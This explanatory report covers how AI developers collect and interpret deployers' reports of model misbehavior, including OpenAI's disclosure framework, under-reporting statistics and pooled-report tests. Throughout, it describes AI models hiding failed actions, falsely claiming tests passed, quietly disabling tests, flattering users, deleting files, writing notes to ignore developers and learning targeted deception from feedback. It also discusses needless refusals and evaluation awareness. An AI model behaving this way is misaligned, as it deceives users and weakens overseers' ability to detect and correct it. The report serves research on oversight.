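OpenAI's firmest promises to reply are to its own staff. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all personnel. According to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, the policy commits OpenAI to acknowledging a concern within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. OpenAI also has a three-day target for acknowledging reports from outsiders, but it covers security flaws, not model behavior.

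Anthropic mostly answered complaints about Claude collectively. In September 2025 it posted notices on its status page. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) reproduces one of them, with the dates of two of the bugs. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had identified the causes by September 12 and published its postmortem on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. In the meantime, some users suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers.

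The faults of 2026 followed a similar course. Anthropic began investigating in early March and explained the causes in late April, when it also reset usage limits for all subscribers. When critics said it hadn't been open enough, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and released the fixes. Both the criticism and the reply can be fair, because even a complete explanation in April came too late for anyone who had spent March wondering whether the fault was in their own code.

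Unlike private replies, a public postmortem also reaches people who never complained. But the airline can't learn from it whether its own wrong deadline was one of the cases. Even a short answer such as "we reproduced this, and the cause is your prompt" would save the airline's engineers days of work. Silence also affects the next report, because engineers who hear nothing will probably lower their estimate of *q*, the chance that a report leads to a fix, even if Anthropic fixed the fault without telling anyone.

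### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days.
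- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will publish it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication will take longer.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

Fried and Sabin mention only employees as able to start a case. An airline that saw an OpenAI model deceive its passengers would presumably have to get someone at OpenAI interested in its report first. OpenAI also expects to use its slowest track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties. A fault inside the airline's product could easily be such a case, because OpenAI would need the airline's logs and its consent to publish them. The cases that deployers see could therefore take the longest to become public.

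The framework applies only to OpenAI. In its account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promises wider testing, slower rollouts and more explanations on X and GitHub, but it sets no deadline for disclosing future problems. OpenAI points out that the industry has no common standard, which leaves Anthropic and Google free to decide what to publish and when.

### Who decides what counts

The obvious objection is that OpenAI is judging its own models. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders exposed some incidents before OpenAI did, including the takeover of the German wiki. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". After the news about the wiki, the company wrote on X that it was "past time" to set standards,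 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is no industry-wide framework with explicit standards, so OpenAI is acting voluntarily. Chen hopes that what the company publishes will help shape shared standards and regulations.

The first six cases support that answer. In one, an unreleased model summarizing its own work during training wrote instructions to its future self to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Nobody outside the company could have discovered them, and if OpenAI had waited for an agreed standard, the public might not have heard about them for years. Real examples will also help regulators write a better definition of misalignment.

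But readers can't tell from the published incidents what OpenAI left out. The earliest incident dates from October 2025, so OpenAI took most of a year to publish at least one of them. The reviewers and the leaders who hear appeals all work for OpenAI. OpenAI could answer much of this objection by publishing how many cases its employees flag and how many it decides not to disclose. Those counts would reveal nothing sensitive about any individual case.

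That would still miss the cases nobody flags. The staff on call on June 27 had the alert, the explanation and the authority to recommend stopping the run, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they wanted to hide anything. They seem to have thought it was normal for agents to hack during a hacking test, and if so, they might not have flagged it under the new framework either.

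## Which behaviors get reported, and what can be inferred from the counts

If Anthropic received 20 reports in three months that Claude had refused a harmless request, and one that it had claimed to have run a software test when it hadn't, the false claims could still be far more common than the refusals. A refusal is hard to miss, but a false claim that the tests passed looks exactly like a true one. The staff would naturally start with the refusals, though, because more of them were reported.

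### From occurrences to reports

The number of reports a developer can expect about a behavior is

expected reports = *N* × *r* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of times people use the model, *r* is the rate of the behavior per use, and *p* is the *reporting probability*, the chance that one occurrence leads to a report that reaches the developer. That probability is the product of four chances, one for each step from noticing the occurrence to sending the report:

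*p* = *p*(noticed) × *p*(traced) × *p*(worth reporting) × *p*(sent).

Each is the chance of passing that step after passing the ones before it. The table applies the formula to 10 million runs of a coding agent, using invented numbers.

| | Needless refusals | False claims of having run a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Occurrences | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 4 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
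| Chance of tracing it to the model | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of thinking it worth reporting | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of sending the report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Reporting probability | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected reports | 20 | 1 |

The false claims are five times as common as the refusals but produce a twentieth as many reports. A developer who used report counts to estimate the relative frequency of the two behaviors would be off by a factor of 100. Nearly all of that error comes from the first step, because users notice 80% of the refusals and only 1% of the false claims.

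The invented rate of false claims isn't unreasonably high. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though that category is broader than false claims about tests, and one session can include many tasks. Some of the behavior would also be hard for a user to notice. Agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, or reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

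Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, partly because the official channels are so confusing. A count of formal reports leaves those out. It also includes mistaken reports, such as complaints about a refusal that came from the deployer's own filter, not the model.

### What silence is worth

What if the developer receives no reports of false claims at all? If each occurrence has its own small, independent chance of leading to a report, the chance of receiving none is exp(−*Nrp*). This falls to 5% when *Nrp* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than

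*r* = 3 / (*N* × *p*).

For false claims, the upper bound on the rate is 3 / (10,000,000 × 1/50,000), or 1.5%. After 10 million runs without a complaint, the developer can therefore rule out only rates that would produce more than 150,000 false claims. The true rate in the example, 0.5%, is well below that bound, and at that rate there is a 37% chance of receiving no complaints. For needless refusals, receiving no complaints over the same number of runs would give a bound of 0.015%, which is 100 times as strict.

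A single report doesn't narrow things down much either. It is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.013% to 2.8%.

These bounds depend on *p*, which developers mostly have to guess. If the real reporting probability for false claims were 1 in 500,000, the bound would rise to 15%. If the probability were below about 1 in 3.3 million, the bound would exceed 100%, and having no reports would not rule out any rate of false claims.

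The assumption of independence is also optimistic. One bank might account for half of all the false claims, and if its engineers never write to Anthropic, none of those claims will lead to a report, however many there are.

### What people do instead of reporting

It is hard to measure how often deployers send reports, because only the developer can count them. Researchers have measured two easier reactions: clicking a rating button and correcting the model in the conversation.

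*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to classify the tone of the programmers' messages. It labeled about 7% of turns negative and about 1% positive, so the messages contained usable feedback on 13 times as many turns as the ratings did. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model's label in 75% of cases. The study left out people who had made ten or fewer requests, and they may behave differently.

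So the programmers did react to bad answers, but mostly by telling the assistant. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of Claude conversations using Anthropic's privacy tool, reports a similar pattern. It found friction in 49.7% of 249,834 chats. Users tried to get past it in 78.7% of the chats where it occurred, and they rejected Claude's work outright in only 1% to 2% of all conversations. Users cause some of the friction themselves, so it isn't a count of model failures, but the figures show that people rarely stop and object.

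Programmers push back even more often when they work with agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or told it that something had failed after roughly 46% of prompts. These programmers are early adopters who work in public, so others may be less demanding.

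In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several inexperienced users said they hadn't known they could give feedback, and some pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked them for any. When a conversation went wrong, people described repeating a request, breaking the task into smaller pieces or giving up.

### Failures that nobody points out

Users correct the errors they notice. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users of an AI agent signaled errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one turn. About 7,000 of their corrections were about lost context, 2,100 about a wrong approach, 1,900 about format, 714 about an ignored instruction and 316 about a hallucination. Hallucinations made up less than 3% of the corrections in these five groups. A user can tell at once that the agent has forgotten her instruction, because she wrote it, but to catch an invented fact she has to know the truth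 already or look it up. The low count could mean that the agent rarely made things up, or that users rarely noticed when it did.

The coding sessions offer a better test because Baumann and colleagues also checked the code with a security scanner. In sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the final code, the scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the programmer and the agent shared the work. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, and they kept a larger share of the agent's code in the first kind (65%, compared with 56%). Security scanners raise false alarms, but there is no obvious reason why they would do so at three times the rate in one kind of session.

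Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure unnoticed failures in general. They had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It classified 63% of them as failures. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong; 12% were visible, and the rest were mixed. In the most common pattern, the user left. In another common one, the model gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

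The 79% share of invisible failures needs some care because nearly two-thirds of the conversations had only one message from the user, who therefore had no chance to object after seeing the reply. In longer conversations, the share fell to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of those that remained were still invisible. The lower failure rate is good news about the models, but the invisibility of the remaining failures is hardly a finding about users, because no user saw the new replies or had a chance to complain about them.

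### When users like the failure

Nam and colleagues found far more complaints than praise in what programmers typed. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 563,612 conversations that users of Claude's chat product had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and found that 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The products and users differ, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but a developer could easily get opposite impressions from its users' ratings and its transcripts.

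Asking people for a score may itself produce more favorable feedback. According to *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users were much more lenient in their explicit ratings than in interviews about the same conversations, and the two were only weakly correlated.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often Claude risks *disempowering* people, a more worrying problem than leniency. By disempowering, they mean leaving people with false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against her, or wrote every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word. The most common severe form was the risk of distorting someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations.

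Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't just that people rate relationship advice more highly than help with spreadsheets.

Among conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already, ratings differed by the type of harm. They were again above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments and then regretted it. This is probably because people rate a conversation poorly when they know it has hurt them, and someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory doesn't know they have been harmed.

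This evidence is limited because users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But it fits what happened in April 2025, when users' ratings favored a version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

### What drug safety has measured

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. They rely partly on *spontaneous reports*, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient chooses to report a suspected side effect. Researchers can estimate how many side effects go unreported by monitoring a group of patients closely and checking which of the effects they find appear in the official system.

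*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, about 1 in 17 side effects was reported, in a field with trained observers and official channels. The invented example's rate of 1 in 500 doesn't look unreasonably low for engineers without such training or channels.

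The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious cases much more reliably. In 19 studies of particular serious or severe reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% of reactions still went unreported. Some studies in general practice found better reporting of serious reactions, but severity made little difference in most of the hospital studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed.

Reporting rates also vary widely for similarly serious events. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction. The national program received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian center, staff had reported the severe skin reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients. If *p* can differ by a factor of 18 between two such groups, a developer shouldn't assume that one value applies to all of its customers.

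Drug researchers can at least estimate *p*, the reporting probability. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of side effects per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of *p*.

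An AI developer could copy this method by asking a few deployers to check a random sample of 20,000 runs by hand. If they found 100 false claims about tests, the rate would be 0.5%, and 10 million runs would contain about 50,000 false claims. If those 10 million runs led to one spontaneous report, the estimate of *p* would be about 1 in 50,000. An estimate based on a single report is very rough, and deployers who agree to check 20,000 runs are probably more careful than most. But it would be better than a guess, and the developer could apply it, with caution, to other behaviors that are equally hard to notice.

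### After a story breaks

Publicity can quickly raise *p*, an effect drug-safety specialists call *stimulated reporting*. After a news story, people may know what to look for, suspect the model and think a report is worthwhile, so the first three chances can all rise at once. If a story about needless refusals raised their reporting probability from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, the developer would get 200 reports instead of 20, even though the model hadn't changed.

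The file deletions of July 2026 show why such a surge is hard to interpret. Matt Shumer's widely read post appeared on July 10, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The new model may have deleted files more often than its predecessors, people may have become more likely to report deletions, or both. OpenAI hasn't published how many reports it received before and after the post, so outsiders can't measure the post's effect.

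OpenAI could partly separate the two explanations by sorting reports by deletion date instead of report date. If many people who wrote in after July 10 had lost their files in May, publicity had made people more likely to report. If nearly all the losses happened after the release, the model would be the more likely cause, although people forget old incidents or lose the evidence.

Publicity can also reduce reporting. Once a fault is in the news, a deployer may reasonably assume that the developer knows about it and not report it. Publicity also leads to mistaken reports. After news that an agent has deleted files, for example, people who lose files for other reasons are likely to suspect the agent first.

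### A rough ranking

The evidence supports a rough ranking of behaviors by how likely people are to report them. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured *p* for each behavior.

| Behavior | Likely reporting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files or data | High | The loss is obvious and expensive |
| Refusing harmless requests | High | The user sees it at once and doesn't get what she wanted |
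| Forgetting context or using the wrong format | Medium | Users notice but usually correct it in the conversation |
| Doing more than the user asked | Medium | Some users object and others are delighted |
| Quiet factual errors | Low | Catching them takes outside knowledge |
| Flattery | Low | Users tend to enjoy it |
| Concealing a failure | Very low | The behavior hides the evidence |

Needless refusals are reported at a high rate only in comparison with behaviors like flattery. Most people who run into one rephrase the request and move on. People do sometimes complain about flattery. OpenAI caught the problem in its GPT-4o update within days, but milder flattery could have lasted much longer.

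Reports also come disproportionately from certain kinds of users. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where answers are easy to check and many users are experts. Coding tools also have the best feedback commands. Developers will therefore receive many reports about code and relatively few about areas such as creative writing, where Potts and Sudhof often found the model pursuing a different goal from the user's without either side mentioning it.

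Expert users may also give the model harder work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes AI agents overselling their work. Its author often gives agents very difficult tasks that are hard to check and lets them run for a long time without supervision, and says this probably makes the behavior both more common and more visible. Both *r* and *p* would then be higher for this user than for most. The post is good evidence that the behavior exists, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an airline would encounter it.

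### Comparing one period with another

A developer doesn't always need to know *p*. If it compares reports of the same behavior in two periods and the reporting probability hasn't changed, *p* cancels out:

*r*₂ / *r*₁ = (reports₂ / *N*₂) / (reports₁ / *N*₁).

If reports of needless refusals rise from 20 to 40 after a new model comes out, while usage stays the same, the rate has probably gone up. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. A rise from one report of false claims to two could easily be chance, so the comparison works best for behaviors that people already report often.

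But *p* often changes. Users look harder for faults in a new model. A more capable model may also make errors that are harder to spot, in which case reports could fall while the behavior became more common.

The share of reports about each behavior is even less reliable than the totals. Suppose a developer receives 90 reports about bad code and 10 about flattery. If a better model reduces the reports about bad code to 40 and those about flattery stay at 10, flattery's share rises from 10% to 20% even though flattery is no more common.

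Sharma and colleagues found that the share of user-rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose over the year they studied, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were responsible. Users might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people might have started rating conversations. Claude might also have made fewer basic mistakes, so people submitted less feedback about those and the troubling conversations made up a larger share of the total.

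### Estimating what everyone missed

Developers can also use two imperfect sources to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use this technique, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

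Now say that deployers' reports have revealed 40 distinct flaws in a model, and a search of usage logs has revealed 60, with 12 flaws in both lists. The reports caught 12 of the 60 flaws in the logs, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all flaws, the total is

40 × 60 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 88 different flaws (40 + 60 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 would remain undiscovered. Because the overlap is only 12, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 265 through chance alone.

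The method requires someone to decide when a report and a log entry describe the same flaw, which is as hard as it is in triage. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a flaw more or less likely to be on the other. Staff can easily violate this assumption by searching the logs for problems that customers have reported. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would drop to 100, even though the model had as many flaws as before. If staff instead search mainly for things users can't see, the results will overlap very little with users' reports, and the estimate will be too high.

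Flaws that nobody notices cause the most serious problem. Searches of usage logs often depend on users' reactions. OpenAI, for example, searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. When a search works this way, unnoticed flaws will be missing from both lists. If the model has another 300 such flaws, the true total is 500, but the calculation still gives 200, because flaws that neither source can find don't affect any of its three numbers.

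OpenAI said in 2026 that its internal monitor had flagged every case its employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging about the kinds of misbehavior that employees notice, but it can't show how much misbehavior neither the employees nor the monitor caught.

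## Using deployers' reports in alignment research

Report counts are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves, but one good report can still give researchers something to experiment on.

### From one report to a test

Suppose the airline's agent, which runs on Claude, tries to refund a passenger and the refund tool returns an error. The agent tells her that the money is on its way. Two weeks later she complains, and an engineer finds the error in the logs and reports the case to Anthropic. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

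Before sending anything, the engineer replaces the passenger's name, booking reference and card details with made-up ones in the same format. The replacements can change how the agent behaves, so she runs both versions at the airline to check that the cleaned one still causes the problem.

A researcher at Anthropic then looks for the smallest case that still fails. The original has a 3,000-word system prompt, nine tools and 14 messages. He deletes half of it, runs the rest, and keeps the deletion if the agent still hides the error. The agent hides it only sometimes, so he needs several runs after each deletion. If it hides the error 14% of the time, there is a 5% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 runs, and he would wrongly think he had deleted something important. He ends up with one tool, one request, one error code and a single line of the airline's prompt: "Keep passengers calm and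 don't discuss technical problems."

He runs this short case 50 times, and the agent hides the failed refund in seven of them, a rate of 14% (95% interval about 7% to 26%). That is too low to meet the 50% rule in OpenAI's safety bounty, but high enough to study.

The interval covers only chance variation in this one case, with this version of the model. Anthropic can't use it to work out how often Claude hides failures in real use, because the case was reported for going wrong and is probably worse than average. To estimate the real rate, the airline could check a random sample of conversations in which a refund failed. If refunds fail in 0.5% of conversations and the agent hides 6% of those failures, it hides a failed refund in 3 out of 10,000 conversations. Using the 14% figure would have given 7.

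Next, the researcher changes one thing at a time. Without the line about technical problems, the agent hides the error in one run out of 50. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two versions about 6% of the time. If he tries ten changes that make no difference, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will produce such a gap. So he runs both versions 200 times. The agent hides the error in 28 runs with the line and 4 without it, so he can be confident that the line matters.

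He still has at least three possible explanations. Claude may have misread the error code, which would be a lack of ability. It may have applied the airline's instruction too broadly. Or training may have taught it to claim success, perhaps because whoever graded its replies couldn't see what the tools had returned. Asking Claude afterwards whether the refund went through helps test the first explanation, because if it says no, it probably understood the code.

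The third explanation makes predictions that only Anthropic can check. If it is right, copies of the model saved late in training should hide failures more often than early copies. The reward signal should score a false "your refund is on its way" above an honest admission of failure, much as OpenAI found that its reward for a playful personality favored goblins. The behavior should also appear in hotel bookings and other tasks where the user can't see the tool's reply.

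Finally, the researcher keeps the case as a test for later models. A new model that passes all 50 runs could still fail up to about 6% of the time, and he would need 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%. He should also write several variants and keep them out of the training data, or a model may learn to pass this one case and go on hiding failures elsewhere.

Few companies publish what happens to each report. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) is a partial exception. It covers Hyperscribe, an AI agent inside an electronic health-record system, whose users sent more than 100 comments in about three months. The team linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to a fix, such as a prompt that better distinguished past from current medication orders. Others came from misunderstandings about how the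 product worked. In one serious case, one patient's data had contaminated another's, and the cause was unclear. The fixes changed prompts and code, so they helped Hyperscribe's users without changing the underlying model.

### Pooling reports

A developer can also learn from many reports that are each too thin to investigate alone. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which people report specific experiences with one AI system, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns in the pool lead to action.

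Two American systems handle reports differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but the bureau concentrates on single cases, and mostly academics have looked for patterns across them. A support desk that closes tickets one by one works the same way. VAERS, the national system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines, instead looks for side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular vaccine.

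The administrator could be the developer, a deployer or an outside body. Anthropic could act on a pattern in reports about Claude or ignore it. A nonprofit could put public pressure on Anthropic, but it would know little beyond the reports and might run out of money.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out a statistical test for such a pool. It looks for groups that send more than their share of reports. Let *u* be a group's share of all use and *v* its share of reports. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

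*v* > *βu*,

where *β* is a threshold chosen by the administrator, such as 2.

An administrator who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm. One of the tests Dai, Gradu and colleagues use avoids this by working like a gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share were exactly *βu*. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

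1 + *λ*(*x* − *βu*),

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the group's share is no higher than *βu*, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. An administrator watching 50 groups could therefore use $1,000 as the alarm level for each, and the chance of any false alarm, however long the test ran, would be at most 5%.

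Suppose airlines account for 4% of Claude's use but send 20% of the reports about hidden failures. With *β* = 2 and the largest bet, each airline report multiplies the money by 1.92 and every other report multiplies it by 0.92. The alarm would sound after roughly 110 reports, or somewhat later in practice because the test has to estimate how much to bet.

An alarm shows that airlines are over-represented among the reports by a factor of at least *β*, but they may just be more likely to report failures. If airlines send at most *b* times as many reports per failure as the average deployer, their true failure rate is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, if *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, their rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

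### How the test performed

Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied the test to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With *β* = 2, the gambling version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Researchers confirmed the pattern only in later studies. However, the experiment's designers already knew which side effect to look for.

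They also used real data on mortgage applications from 2019, but had to simulate the reports. With *β* = 1.2, the test needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports to flag its first group, depending on who they assumed would complain. The groups it flagged had in fact been refused loans despite healthy finances about 1.7 times as often as average. With *β* = 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

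Developers would find some of the test's assumptions hard to meet. Anthropic would have to know each group's share of use, including use through cloud platforms. It would also need a reasonable value for *b*. If deployers' reporting rates differed by a factor of 18, as reporting rates for severe skin reactions did in drug safety, *β* would have to be above 18 before an alarm proved anything about the model. The test is therefore more useful for comparing similar deployers, such as airlines with and without a particular tool, than for comparing airlines with software companies.

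The basic version also assumes that reports are independent, but one person who files many reports can violate that assumption. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback at a large US hospital system on a tool that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 visits. Only 55 of the 470 doctors commented, and one wrote 151 comments. When software grouped the safety-related comments by topic, problems in sleep medicine made up 17%, apparently because one sleep specialist had sent so many. Even if all the specialist's reports were correct, they don't show that the tool is worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology.

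Counting each doctor only once would remove that distortion but discard evidence from the person who checked most carefully. It might be better to look for patterns by counting doctors rather than comments, while still reading every comment to find causes.

### Tests from real traffic

Pooling reports covers only what people report. Since December 2025, OpenAI researchers have been describing a method that replays real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and has another model grade the new replies for misbehavior. This method also covers conversations that nobody complained about.

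*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

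For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every misbehavior's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. But when a rate changed by at least half, which is the kind of change a developer most needs to know about, the forecasts came closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

Tests of this kind are also much harder for a model to tell apart from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or an evaluation, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model also raised the question of whether it was being evaluated in its own reasoning in about 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

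The short version of the airline's case, with one tool and invented details, is the best one for finding the cause, but it probably looks like a test to a model. Anthropic should therefore also keep the long version, with the full prompt and all nine tools, for checking later models.

### What deployers could add

Chat conversations contain little agent behavior. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on the publicly available WildChat conversations. Most predictions were surprisingly good for data that was two to three years old. But for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

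Developers have some agent data of their own. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with Codex. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model simulated the tools' replies. At first, a third model shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

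An airline could supply much of the same material for its booking system, including tool replies and a test copy of the system. Anthropic could then see how a new model handles a refund that times out halfway through, a case unlikely to appear in public chats or its own programmers' sessions.

Researchers could use reported cases to decide where to sample more heavily, though the cases wouldn't show how common a failure is. If failed refunds are rare, researchers can include many of them in a test and then weight the results by how often refunds fail in real use. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare dangers in general.

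### Why reports make a poor reward

Training a model to get fewer bad reports, without investigating what caused them, may not reduce its failures, because the number of reports also falls when failures become harder to notice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, as the airline's agent did with the refund.

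In another setting, simulated users described temptations such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for harmful encouragement, it learned to recognize those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would hardly change, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect this behavior.

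The obvious remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

These were small models from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. The experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted deception, but not that it usually does. Later work with real users found milder versions of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users gave to about 0.1% of replies. When training gave these reactions the most weight,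 they rose by 28% in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models trained too heavily on the reactions would add lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more of them.

The same study found that a model trained to predict the reactions could forecast fairly accurately which new chat models users would like, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. So feedback that is risky to use as a training target can still be a good measurement, as long as nobody trains the chat model to raise it.

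*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with models that predict users' reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when flattery is common. The team used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, not directly as a reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of one reaction, which makes it easier to see what a model is exploiting.

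Reports from deployers would probably be even easier to exploit than hearts. An airline that audits its agent's refunds will catch a false claim that an airline without audits would miss. A model trained to avoid complaints could learn to be honest only with airlines that audit, if anything in the prompt revealed whether the airline does.

Every fix to a model's behavior involves training, so reports always influence the reward somehow, but the steps in between matter. In the refund case, a researcher finds the cause, corrects the reward that favored false success, and checks the result on cases the model hasn't trained on. Those cases may expose a fix that merely hides the problem better, which a drop in complaints wouldn't reveal. Sheahan follows the same principle at OpenAI, where users' worsening mood is used to select conversations for inspection, not as a training target.

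### Four ways to get better evidence

Developers could correct some of the bias in voluntary reports by changing how they collect evidence. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Design | Cost | Privacy problem | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid panel of deployers that review random conversations | About $60,000 a month for 10,000 conversations | Staff read customers' conversations that nobody complained about | Companies that agree to join are more careful than most |
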